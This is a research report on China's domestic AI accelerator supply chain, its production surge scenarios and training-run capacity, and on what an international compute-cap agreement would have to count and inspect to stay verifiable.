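Huawei's own team gives the clearest account of pre-training. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a 718-billion-parameter model that Huawei says performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1. The team raised utilisation from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30% on about 6,000, which processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take 79 days. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that the same techniques raised utilisation by a relative 35% for a smaller model.

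China Telecom's Xing 4 is the best-documented large run by a company other than Huawei. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes the 285-billion-parameter version and says the company is now training a trillion-parameter model on Ascend. At 30% utilisation, the 8,192 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes the largest run, which took "millions of accelerator-days" on "AI ASIC superpods" and never rolled back to an earlier checkpoint. Meituan has said only that its chips are domestic and have less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that they were Ascend 910Bs or similar. They calculate that the run would take about 33 days at 30% utilisation, after allowing for downtime. They say LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so it is a large model but not a leading one.

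These runs show that engineers can keep thousands of Ascend chips working together for weeks. The runs are weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can produce, because the 910B and 910C relied largely on foreign dies and memory. No developer has yet reported a large pre-training run on the 950, whose dies come from SMIC.

### DeepSeek and Zhipu

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, a model it planned for 2025, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the company could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, because of unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference (running finished models).

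DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Huawei said that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, but did not say which part, according to a Reuters report carried by The Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, but an unnamed Trump administration official told Reuters that it had. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think DeepSeek's Ascend chips could plausibly handle most of its inference and post-training, but find no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

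DeepSeek's next model, V5, may settle the question. The company reportedly plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training it in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the report to industry sources quoted by a Chinese newspaper.

Claims about Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, need similar care. Zhipu says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips, according to eWEEK's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). A post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-5*, cites Reuters for the same claim about Zhipu's much larger language model. But the section on Chinese chips in Zhipu's technical report, also called *GLM-5* (2026), describes how the company adapted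 the finished model for inference on seven kinds of chips. It does not show which chips Zhipu used for training.

Strong Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) therefore do not show that domestic chips suffice. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on Nvidia hardware, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference, but that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them. Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has since confirmed pre-training its Seed-OSS series on domestic chips, but they do not give the number of chips or the utilisation.

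### Why inference is easier

A developer can serve users from many separate copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. If a chip fails, only the users of that copy have to wait or switch to another copy. In training, all the chips work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their updates to its weights, so one slow machine can delay thousands of others.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that an Nvidia GB300 does about three times as much inference as an Ascend 950DT, but eight to ten times as much training. The training ratio may be too high, because it depends on developers using Nvidia's chips efficiently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports utilisation of only 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 21%, a B300 performs about 0.47 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 1.8 times as many as a 910C at 34%. The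 comparison is loose because the two models are very different, but it shows that low utilisation is not limited to Huawei's chips.

### CUDA, CANN and the missing software

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent. Both include tools for moving data between chips, as well as *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one kind of calculation on a particular chip. A poorly written kernel gives the right answer but leaves most of the chip idle.

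Researchers have been writing and correcting code for CUDA since 2007, while Huawei first released CANN in 2018. China Telecom's team said that moving to a domestic framework meant starting from zero and reproducing each step, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The team's trillion-parameter model at one point had a lower training error than its 285-billion-parameter model but did worse in tests. The team traced the problem to tiny numerical differences between the training and inference software, which had not harmed the smaller model.

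The gap affects inference too. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) examines vLLM, a popular program for serving models, on Ascend chips. Ascend support comes from a separate plug-in that rewrites large parts of vLLM, and which features work depends on the version.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team in Shenzhen post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. With the publicly available setup, utilisation was 11.67%. Communication between chips took 52% of the measured time. DeepSeek's *sparse attention*, which looks up only the most relevant parts of a long text, took about a quarter of the remaining time and left the chips' matrix units mostly idle, while ordinary matrix multiplications kept them more than 90% busy. The team raised utilisation to 34.22% by dividing the work differently among the chips, sharing more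 of it with the ordinary processors and rewriting the slowest kernels.

That is almost three times as much training from the same chips. Tom's Hardware had dismissed an earlier announcement of the work because it gave no benchmarks or efficiency figures. The technical report largely addresses that objection. But post-training is a much smaller job than pre-training, as the article also pointed out.

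China Telecom's gains were smaller because it began with tuned software. It found that a model with 45 wide layers trained about 10% faster on Ascend than one with 60 narrow layers, since larger matrices suit the 910C's most powerful circuits. Dividing the model among the chips differently added about 14.5% on long texts. In a promotional livestream reported by 量子位, the team claimed that its chips went from 60% to 93% of the training efficiency of Nvidia chips with equal computing power. This is hard to check without a published utilisation figure.

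Epoch AI describes a feedback loop that could narrow the gap further. Nvidia improved its software partly because leading laboratories kept finding weaknesses in it, and export controls now push Chinese laboratories to do the same for Huawei's. By September 2026, Huawei counted more than 40 models trained natively on Ascend and CANN. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) says CANN has more than four million developers, though CUDA still has a far larger base. On 1 December, DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve models on Ascend, according to Chi and Xu.

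AI can now do some of the programming. The Shenzhen team used an AI agent to tune its kernels, and *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes AI-written training software for Ascend, tested on models of up to about a billion parameters. A shortage of engineers has been a large part of CANN's problem, so AI programming may help Huawei more than Nvidia. A state planning a breakout could also hide better software much more easily than another chip plant.

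### Better methods need fewer chips

GPT-4 and Kimi K3 seem to have used about the same amount of compute for pre-training, but K3, released three years later, is far more capable. The difference comes from better model designs, training data and methods, and from reinforcement learning, which the pre-training figures don't include.

Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, in line with published estimates for language models up to 2023. A model that takes 276,000 Ascend 950s to train today would take 92,000 after one year, about 31,000 after two and about 10,000 after three. But leading developers also use these improvements in larger training runs, so the number of chips needed to match their models can keep rising.

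Reducing the arithmetic in a training run does not always reduce the number of Ascend chips needed by the same proportion. Sparse attention requires fewer operations, but in the Shenzhen team's first setup it left the matrix units idle for lack of data. Chinese developers increasingly design models around the chips they have, as China Telecom did with its wider layers. They also publish many of their methods, so a state would not need to rediscover them, but it would still need computing power for experiments to adapt them to its own chips.

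If the cap is fixed, the number of chips needed to exceed it stays the same, but the resulting model gets better over time. At the same assumed rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP run two years from now would produce a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, nearly as much as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0.

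## How quickly could a state surge production?

Epoch AI estimates that a wafer entering a 7 nm-class plant takes about five months to become a finished accelerator. In the first five months of a breakout, a state can therefore finish only the accelerators whose wafers it had already started, plus any it can assemble from stock. New orders, money and machines can increase output only after that.

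### A month-by-month model

The number of accelerators a state finishes each month is

working accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (logic sets, memory sets, package starts)

For an Ascend 950, a logic set is two working dies and a memory set is the memory for one package. Package starts are the number of packages that assembly plants can begin in a month. Stockpiled sets count the same as new ones, and leftover sets carry over to the next month.

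Nikkei Asia's sources thought China was making at most 20,000 wafers a month. At 25 logic sets per wafer, as in the earlier yield example, that would supply 500,000 logic sets a month. Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM is enough for only 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in all of 2026. If a fifth of packages fail, those accelerators need 300,000 logic sets, or 18 days of production. With HBM alone, a state would therefore have far more logic than it could use. It could build several times as many accelerators if it also accepted slower memory.

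### What can a state speed up, and how soon?

| Measure | Time until extra accelerators appear |
|---|---|
| Assembling stocked parts | Probably one to two months |
| Using slower memory and partly defective dies | One to two months for parts in hand, five for new ones |
| Switching wafers from phone chips | Five months |
| Raising yield | Gradual, over a year or more |
| Adding tools to existing halls | One to two years |
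| Building new plants | About 28 months |

Stocked parts are the fastest source because they have already been through wafer processing, which takes most of the five months. A reserve can also be cheap and quick to build. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million Samsung HBM stacks bought just before the 2024 controls at more than $1 billion. Buying later costs more. Reuters reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

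Huawei has made the 950PR, which uses slower memory, in volume since early 2026. The supply of that memory should not be a problem. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT announced mass production of two denser LPDDR chips in September. Supplying enough memory for 15,000 logic wafers a month would take about 40,000 of CXMT's ordinary DRAM wafers a month, or 11% of its output.

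Huawei can also sell Ascend 950s with only 28 of their 36 cores working. A state trying to surge production could go back through its rejected dies for usable ones, if it had kept them. But a 28-core accelerator does 22% less arithmetic than a full one while using as much memory and packaging, so giving these dies HBM would be wasteful.

Switching wafers from phones to accelerators takes effect after five months. SMIC has almost no idle capacity to use instead. It ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and its total capacity grew by less than 2% over the quarter, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC already moves wafers between customers, and its co-chief executive said it had changed its allocation because Chinese demand was growing fastest, as Ma reported in November. Phone chips fell from 21.5% to 14.3% of its wafer revenue in a year, but total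 revenue grew by a third, so revenue from phone chips fell by only about a tenth.

If accelerators took 15,000 of China's 20,000 wafers, the country would lose roughly 30 million of its more than 50 million phone processors a year. Patel and colleagues think Huawei could give up phone chips without much strategic harm, because Xiaomi and Oppo get theirs from TSMC. In an open breakout, TSMC might stop supplying those companies too, but a determined government could tolerate a shortage of new phones.

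### How fast do yields improve?

To raise yield, engineers must find the cause of a defect, change a step and wait for new wafers to go through the plant. Each round takes weeks or months. A surge gives them more wafers to learn from, but mistakes may also become more common as the plant trains new staff and starts up new machines.

If SMIC's defect density fell over two years from the example's 0.26 per square centimetre to 0.11, TSMC's level in 2020, a wafer would supply 25 logic sets at the start, 36 after one year and 46 after two. This assumes that defect density halves about every 19 months.

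This rate of improvement may be too fast or too slow, because the Ascend 910C's yield is disputed. SMIC improved faster than this if the yield nearly doubled between 2024 and early 2025, but did not improve at all if it stayed at 20%.

Progress on HBM has been slow. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to Reuters, and its yield was still poor in October 2026. The company has sent customers a second version designed to improve the yield. CXMT has sometimes beaten forecasts. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* reported that it had started producing this older generation before its 2026 target. But according to Downing, that early start had still not led to volume production in November 2026, so an announcement of "mass production" is a poor guide to how much memory will follow.

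### Adding tools and building plants

A large chip plant has about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections for power, gases, water and chemicals, according to Semiconductor Digest. Even in a finished hall, workers have to make all these connections and engineers adjust each machine before it can process wafers for sale.

SMIC's plans suggest how long a surge takes. In August 2025, TrendForce relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. One plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was due to start by the end of 2025, and two more in 2026. Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) reports that in December 2025, SMIC, a national chip fund and Shanghai's state funds agreed to invest $7.8 billion in the subsidiary that runs the 7 nm process. Designers were still competing for scarce 7 nm-class wafers in summer 2026, so the expansion either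 ran late or failed to keep up with demand.

Shilov's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites more optimistic figures from the bank UBS: 30,000 to 50,000 "advanced" wafers a month in 2025, 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026, and a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. These figures include 28 nm and 22 nm processes, so the 7 nm-class part must be smaller. UBS's wording could also mean that the 2025 and 2026 figures are capacity added each year rather than total capacity.

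A new plant takes much longer. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers about 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce reports the study's averages from groundbreaking to production as 682 days worldwide, 701 in China and 584 in Japan. At the Chinese average, a plant begun on the day of a breakout would start production after 23 months and finish its first accelerators after 28. An emergency programme might save a few months, but it would still be starting up a difficult process with a new workforce. Hua Hong, which already had experience with older processes, expected only several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of its first year, according to heise.

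Plants already under construction matter more in the first two years. CXMT is building one for volume production in 2027, and its existing plants in Hefei and Beijing are running at full capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. YMTC, which mostly makes flash memory, plans to use about half of a new Wuhan plant for DRAM. A state could prepare for a breakout years ahead by building plants like these, since they also have ordinary commercial uses.

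### Three scenarios

The scenarios assume that China decides to break out on 1 January 2027 and builds only Ascend 950s. China already starts 6,000 wafers a month for accelerators, enough to make 120,000 working accelerators a month, or 1.44 million a year. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

| Assumption | Cautious | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator wafers per month, years 1, 2 and 3 | 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 | 15,000, 30,000, 50,000 |
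| Logic sets per wafer | 25 | 25 |
| Package starts per month | 150,000, rising by 10,000 every month | 150,000, rising by 50,000 every month |
| Packages that work | 80% | 80% |
| HBM wafers per month on the first day | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| HBM wafers per month after 1, 2 and 3 years | 30,000, 55,000, 100,000 | 55,000, 100,000, 145,000 |
| HBM sets per HBM wafer | 4 | 4 |

In the ambitious case, accelerators get half of China's 100,000-wafer target in the third year. The HBM figures in that case follow SemiAnalysis's forecast through 2028 and then continue at the same pace, while those in the cautious case lag by a year. Both cases exclude HBM from wafers started before the breakout, because so little was in production. The programme gets all of CXMT's HBM, and accelerators without HBM use LPDDR.

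Packaging is the most uncertain part of the estimate. Huawei's 2026 output implies about 150,000 package starts a month, but there is no good public figure for how fast that could grow. China has several large packaging companies, and Epoch AI notes that American export controls exclude many die-bonding tools.

The second scenario adds a reserve of 4 million foreign 24-gigabyte HBM stacks, which would fit the smaller 950DT. At $15 per gigabyte, the reserve would have cost $1.4 billion.

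In the third scenario, China has no reserve and loses all foreign supply of tools, parts and servicing on the first day. In the ambitious case, plants keep wafer starts at their first-day surge level for three years by taking parts from idle machines and finding enough photoresist. The cautious case follows SemiAnalysis's warning that plants could stop within six months. Wafer starts fall steadily to zero over those six months, though the plants finish the wafers already in process.

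The results are cumulative, in millions of working accelerators. Each counts as half an H100.

| | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic parts only | 0.8–0.9 | 1.9–2.7 | 5.0–8.4 | 9.3–18.4 |
| – with HBM | 0.02–0.1 | 0.3–0.8 | 1.5–3.2 | 3.9–7.2 |
| Foreign HBM reserve | 0.8–0.9 | 1.9–2.7 | 5.0–8.4 | 9.3–18.4 |
| – with HBM | 0.8–0.9 | 1.1–1.6 | 2.3–4.0 | 4.7–8.0 |
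| Foreign support cut off | 0.8–0.9 | 1.2–2.7 | 1.2–6.3 | 1.2–9.9 |
| – with HBM | 0.01–0.1 | 0.05–0.7 | 0.05–1.8 | 0.05–3.0 |

Without any surge, China would make 0.7 million accelerators in six months and 1.4 million in a year. The surge would barely change the six-month figure, because nearly all of those accelerators would come from wafers already in the plants, and an embargo would barely change it either.

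The HBM reserve lets the state build 950DTs instead of 950PRs, which matters most at the start, when there is almost no domestic HBM. It doesn't increase the total number of accelerators. To finish more accelerators in the first six months, the state would also need a reserve of logic dies. One million sets would raise the six-month total to between 0.9 and 1.6 million, depending on how fast packaging could expand.

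### How long until there are enough for a frontier run?

The next table gives the month in which China would finish making enough accelerators for a 120-day training run, using domestic parts and excluding the chips it already has. The larger run, 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is roughly the size of a frontier run at the end of 2026 if the trend continues. The low-utilisation rows assume the chips run at about 11% of peak speed.

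| Training run | Ascend 950s needed | No surge | Cautious | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP, 35% utilisation | 276,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, low utilisation | 850,000 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 35% utilisation | 1.4 million | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, low utilisation | 4.3 million | 36 | 22 | 18 |

A surge halves the wait for the largest target but saves little time on a modest one, which ordinary production reaches almost as soon. Better software would save even more time, because raising utilisation from 11% to 35% cuts the wait for the larger run by at least ten months in every column.

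If the state wants HBM in all the accelerators for the smallest run, relying on domestic supply delays the run from month 3 to between months 8 and 12. The reserve removes that delay. With foreign support cut off, the ambitious case still reaches the 1.4 million target in month 8, as before, but the cautious case stops at 1.2 million.

These times depend on Chinese plants running at full commercial speed before the breakout. If an agreement had already stopped accelerator production, the plants would have no half-finished Ascend wafers on the first day. Using only domestic parts, the state would then have 0.2 to 0.3 million accelerators after six months, instead of 0.8 to 0.9 million, and 1.3 to 2.1 million after a year. Stopping production in advance would slow the state much more in those first six months than an embargo imposed on the day of the breakout.

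The ranges leave out some large uncertainties. If SMIC's capacity is closer to SemiAnalysis's 60,000 wafers a month, the ambitious case could reach 4 million accelerators in the first year, limited by packaging. If yields improve as in the example above, the ambitious total rises from 8.4 to 10.2 million after two years and from 18.4 to 24.6 million after three. In the cautious case, better yields hardly help, because the plants could not package many more dies.

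### Which penalties cost time?

A government can pay higher prices much more easily than it can make up for delays. If SMIC doubled the $15,000 wafer price assumed earlier, 15,000 wafers a month would cost an extra $2.7 billion a year, about a third of the money put into its 7 nm subsidiary. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs complicated their efforts to increase production. These increases would hurt a cloud company but would not stop a government from ordering the chips.

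HBM adds delay as well as expense, because CXMT needs more tools before it can make much more of it. Low logic yields also cause delay when the plants are at full capacity. If a wafer supplied only 14 logic sets instead of 25, the ambitious case would take ten months instead of eight to reach 1.4 million accelerators. If the plants had spare capacity, buying more wafers would make up for the same poor yield without delay.

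Electricity supply in China depends mainly on money, but connecting new sites can take time. In the ambitious case, China finishes 150,000 H100-equivalents a month in the second half of the first year. At CloudMatrix's efficiency, each month's output needs another 330 megawatts of power and cooling. If the state had not prepared the sites, accelerators could sit unused in warehouses.

Waiting for a better chip may not help either. Huawei's 960DT, due in early 2027, should be twice as fast as the 950DT in 8-bit arithmetic, but it will probably use the same N+3 process, so most of the gain must come from more silicon. Computing power per wafer would then change little, and each 960DT needs three times as much HBM as a 950DT. Switching would make sense if packaging were the limit, because each package would provide twice the computing power. Otherwise, a state trying to increase production quickly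 would do better to keep making the 950, whose problems it already knows.

### The race and the cap

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. In the ambitious case, China would make about 2.9 million that year, or 3% as many. That would be far too few to compete commercially, and China would also be poorly placed to train the world's best model if other countries kept developing AI.

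The number of Ascend 950s needed for a frontier run depends heavily on what the others do. The first row below assumes that frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, and the second assumes that an agreement stops their growth at the December 2026 level. Both rows assume 35% utilisation.

| Millions of accelerators | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed if the frontier keeps growing | 3.1 | 6.9 | 35 | 170 |
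| Needed if the frontier stops | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Made from domestic parts | 0.8–0.9 | 1.9–2.7 | 5.0–8.4 | 9.3–18.4 |

If the frontier keeps growing, China has 28% to 39% of the accelerators it needs after a year, but only 5% to 11% after three. If the frontier stops growing, the same plants and chips give it enough within the first year and at least six times what it needs by the third. A compute cap therefore makes slow and inefficient production far more useful to a state that breaks it, because the cap restrains everyone else.

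China would not need a surge to reach the much lower threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. It could wait for a routine delivery or keep back a few thousand accelerators it had already made.

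## What would an international compute agreement have to count and inspect?

Most proposals for limiting AI compute depend on very few companies being able to make the chips. ASML makes all the EUV machines, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced logic and dominates packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the positions of ASML and TSMC as one of its four reasons for optimism about verifying AI agreements. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls this concentration a "governance asset" and thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold.

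### Which chokepoints survive?

China's domestic industry has already got around several of these suppliers.

| Chokepoint | Does China's domestic industry still depend on it? |
|---|---|
| EUV machines from ASML | Not for 7 nm-class chips |
| Logic dies from TSMC | No, but SMIC's process is less dense |
| Advanced packaging by TSMC | Apparently not |
| HBM from the three large makers | Partly: CXMT's yields are poor, but the Ascend 950PR needs no HBM |
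| Immersion DUV scanners from ASML and Nikon | Yes for large expansions, less so for current output |
| Foreign photoresist, lasers and spare parts | Yes |

Lithography is the strongest remaining chokepoint. CSIS calls it China's "most stubborn bottleneck" and reports that SMEE, the leading Chinese scanner maker, has only 4% of the world market even for the older machines in which it is strongest.

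Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concede that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but still think monitoring chip production is feasible. The website If Anyone Builds It has an almost identical passage without the remark about China.

When a state no longer depends on foreign chipmakers, it is harder to deny it chips but not necessarily harder to count them. China's own supply chain is also concentrated in a small number of companies. SMIC and Hua Hong make its 7 nm-class logic, CXMT and XMC are its main prospective suppliers of HBM, and a few plants linked to Huawei may join them. Inspectors could cover these companies about as easily as TSMC and the Korean memory makers, but they would need China's consent. When nearly all accelerators came from TSMC, inspectors could have counted China's supply without entering the country.

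### What Article VI would require

Under Article VI of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fabrication of its logic and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared data centre. If they could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a plant can keep producing chips for many more. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but selling the machines that make them would need the unanimous approval of an executive council, initially the United States and China. The council would consider the risk of the buyer later withdrawing from the agreement.

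This rule leaves a gap for DUV scanners. It applies to equipment for making AI chips, while another paragraph leaves members free to trade equipment for other advanced chips. A plant can use the same ASML scanner for 28 nm car chips and for Ascend dies, so a buyer's stated purpose would decide which paragraph applied. It would work better for a treaty to classify machines by what they can do, as the American Enterprise Institute proposes for export controls.

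Halting production would be difficult at SMIC for a similar reason. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity data to verify that a plant has shut down. That works if the whole plant closes, but SMIC makes phone processors and accelerators on the same processes. Closing its 7 nm-class lines would deprive China of more than 50 million phone chips a year. If the lines stayed open, somebody would have to go inside to check that they were making only phone chips.

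### How many chips would break each threshold?

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which limit the compute used in a training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP.

The next table shows how many Ascend 950s would be needed to reach each limit in 120 days at 35% utilisation, and how many logic wafers would be needed to make them at the yields in the earlier example.

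| Limit (FLOP) | Ascend 950s | Logic wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 276 | 14 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,760 | 140 |
| 10²⁷ | 276,000 | 14,000 |

Inspectors would have to look for industrial quantities of chips under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but account for almost every wafer under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

A limit that is generous today may soon have to be lowered. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ after about six years at the slowest rate, and after less than two at the fastest. Parties that wanted to keep the same capability out of reach would have to lower the limit or restrict research into better methods.

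Scher and colleagues would also ban additional training above 10²³ FLOP on existing models, because nobody can recall the open-weight ones. Any run above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about a week, would need approval. Inspectors would count the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so training in a shorter number format would not reduce the total.

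### What should inspectors count?

| Unit | Does it cover the Ascend 950? | Does it cover stockpiled parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made with EUV | No | Hardly |
| Chips made at 28 nm or finer | Yes, along with phone chips and many others | Logic dies, if the wording includes unpackaged ones |
| Individual chips at least as fast as an H100 | No | No |
| Total computing power of all accelerators | Yes | Only after assembly |
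| HBM stacks | The 950DT, but not the 950PR | Memory only |
| Logic dies, packaged or not | Yes | Logic dies only |
| DUV scanners | No, only the capacity to make it | No |

A rule based on EUV or the leading edge would miss all of China's domestic output. The 28 nm threshold that Scher and colleagues use for "advanced" chips avoids this, but it covers so many products that inspectors would need another test to identify the accelerators.

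Speed is a poor test if applied to each chip separately. On the scale used in American export rules, the H100 scores 15,824, Huawei's Ascend 910C about 12,500 and its 950DT about 8,800. A rule that covered only chips scoring at least as high as the H100 would miss every accelerator Huawei sells today, though it would cover the 960DT, which is planned for 2027 and would score about 16,000.

Scher and colleagues instead add together all the chips in a cluster. Monitoring starts when a cluster exceeds either the computing power of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Huawei's chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them reaches the memory limit with far fewer chips. Nine 950DTs with 144 gigabytes each would exceed the memory limit, but it would take 29 to exceed the computing limit.

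Nearly all AI chips once used HBM, but Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably does not, so counting HBM may no longer be a good way to find accelerators. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The 950PR does have those circuits. It makes up half the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, so inspectors who looked only for HBM would miss about 380,000 H100-equivalents that year. Counting the 950PR's memory instead would not identify accelerators, because CXMT sells similar memory for phones in huge quantities.

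The draft does not clearly cover parts that a state stockpiled before the agreement. Its register covers clusters of finished AI chips, and its production rules concentrate on new chips, so neither clearly applies to HBM that Samsung made in 2024. Article VI mentions "key inputs to chip production", which the parties could extend to loose dies and memory, but they would have to do so explicitly and declare what they held at the start. The draft is more explicit about broken chips, which it counts as working until inspectors certify their destruction. It also normally forbids salvaging their parts. These rules matter for Huawei because it can sell accelerators with faulty cores and could reuse the memory from failed packages.

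A register of the 343 DUV scanners that China has received since 2012 seems practical, because the machines are large, expensive and few. It should include second-hand machines and parts, since TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the builders of China's EUV prototype used older ASML components from secondary markets. But a register would not show what each machine was printing. By the earlier estimate, 17 scanners could support China's reported 7 nm-class output, and most of the others make memory and older chips. A limit on the number of scanners low enough to prevent accelerator production would therefore shut down much of China's ordinary chip industry.

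An agreement would need several measures. Total computing power is the best measure for finished accelerators because it doesn't depend on who made them or how. Separate registers would have to cover loose logic dies and HBM, and a count of lithography scanners would show how fast a state could add to its stock.

### Secret production at known plants

*How to Catch a GPU* argues that plants making frontier AI chips cannot be kept secret today because they are too large and complex. This is probably true of DUV plants too, since they need many machines and take a long time to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Barnett and co-authors consider the methods for spotting new plants highly mature.

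According to the same taxonomy, controls on plants weaken as the compute threshold falls, because a smaller and simpler plant would be enough. In its assessment, hidden data centres would probably become the bigger problem first, since even a small plant is easier to find than the cluster it supplies. But a state with a known plant doesn't need a secret one to make a few hundred or a few thousand accelerators. An agreement with a low threshold therefore depends mainly on good accounting of chips at SMIC and CXMT, including those from their research and pilot lines.

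That accounting would have to be very precise. Suppose a plant starts 6,000 accelerator wafers a month, each with 143 candidate dies for the Ascend 950. If the plant declares a yield of 35% when the true figure is 36%, about 8,600 working dies a month go undeclared. After packaging losses, that is enough for 3,400 accelerators, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents. One month's undeclared accelerators could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about ten days at 35% utilisation. Inspectors would therefore have to count every die, including the defective ones, and follow each until it was packaged or destroyed, rather than calculate output from the number of wafers and a typical yield.

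Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they track declared material through a plant. Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles were less intrusive. Inspectors stayed outside former missile factories, where they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and sometimes x-ray them. This approach would not work well for chips, because a box of accelerator dies looks much like a box of phone dies.

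Inspectors would therefore need to go inside, which the host might resist. Harack and colleagues argue that a person walking through a data centre learns little beyond the layout and the hardware. A chip plant is probably more sensitive, because its choice of tools and the order of its manufacturing steps are valuable secrets. SMIC would worry about revealing them to American inspectors, as would TSMC with Chinese inspectors.

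Of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, six track chip production in some form, but only three include plant inspections and two include production caps and export controls on plant equipment.

### Inefficient clusters are easier to see

If chips escaped the accounting, inspectors would have to find the data centre that held them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips instead of data centres, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

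*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, the size at which they need distinctive cooling equipment. The estimate relies on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it.

Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. Older or less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work, so a site that uses them is easier to detect than an H100 site with the same computing capacity. The table uses the earlier estimates for CloudMatrix and older processes, which include servers and cooling.

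| Hardware | H100-equivalents at 10 MW | Power for 1,600 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 10,000 | 1.6 MW |
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix | 4,500 | 3.5 MW |
| V100-type chip, 14 nm | 2,300 | 7 MW |
| V100-type chip, 28 nm | 600–1,400 | 11–26 MW |

The energy penalty more than halves the computing power a site could contain before satellites were likely to detect it. This helps detection with a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, since a cluster of 276,000 Ascend 950s would draw hundreds of megawatts. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, only the 28 nm cluster would exceed 10 megawatts.

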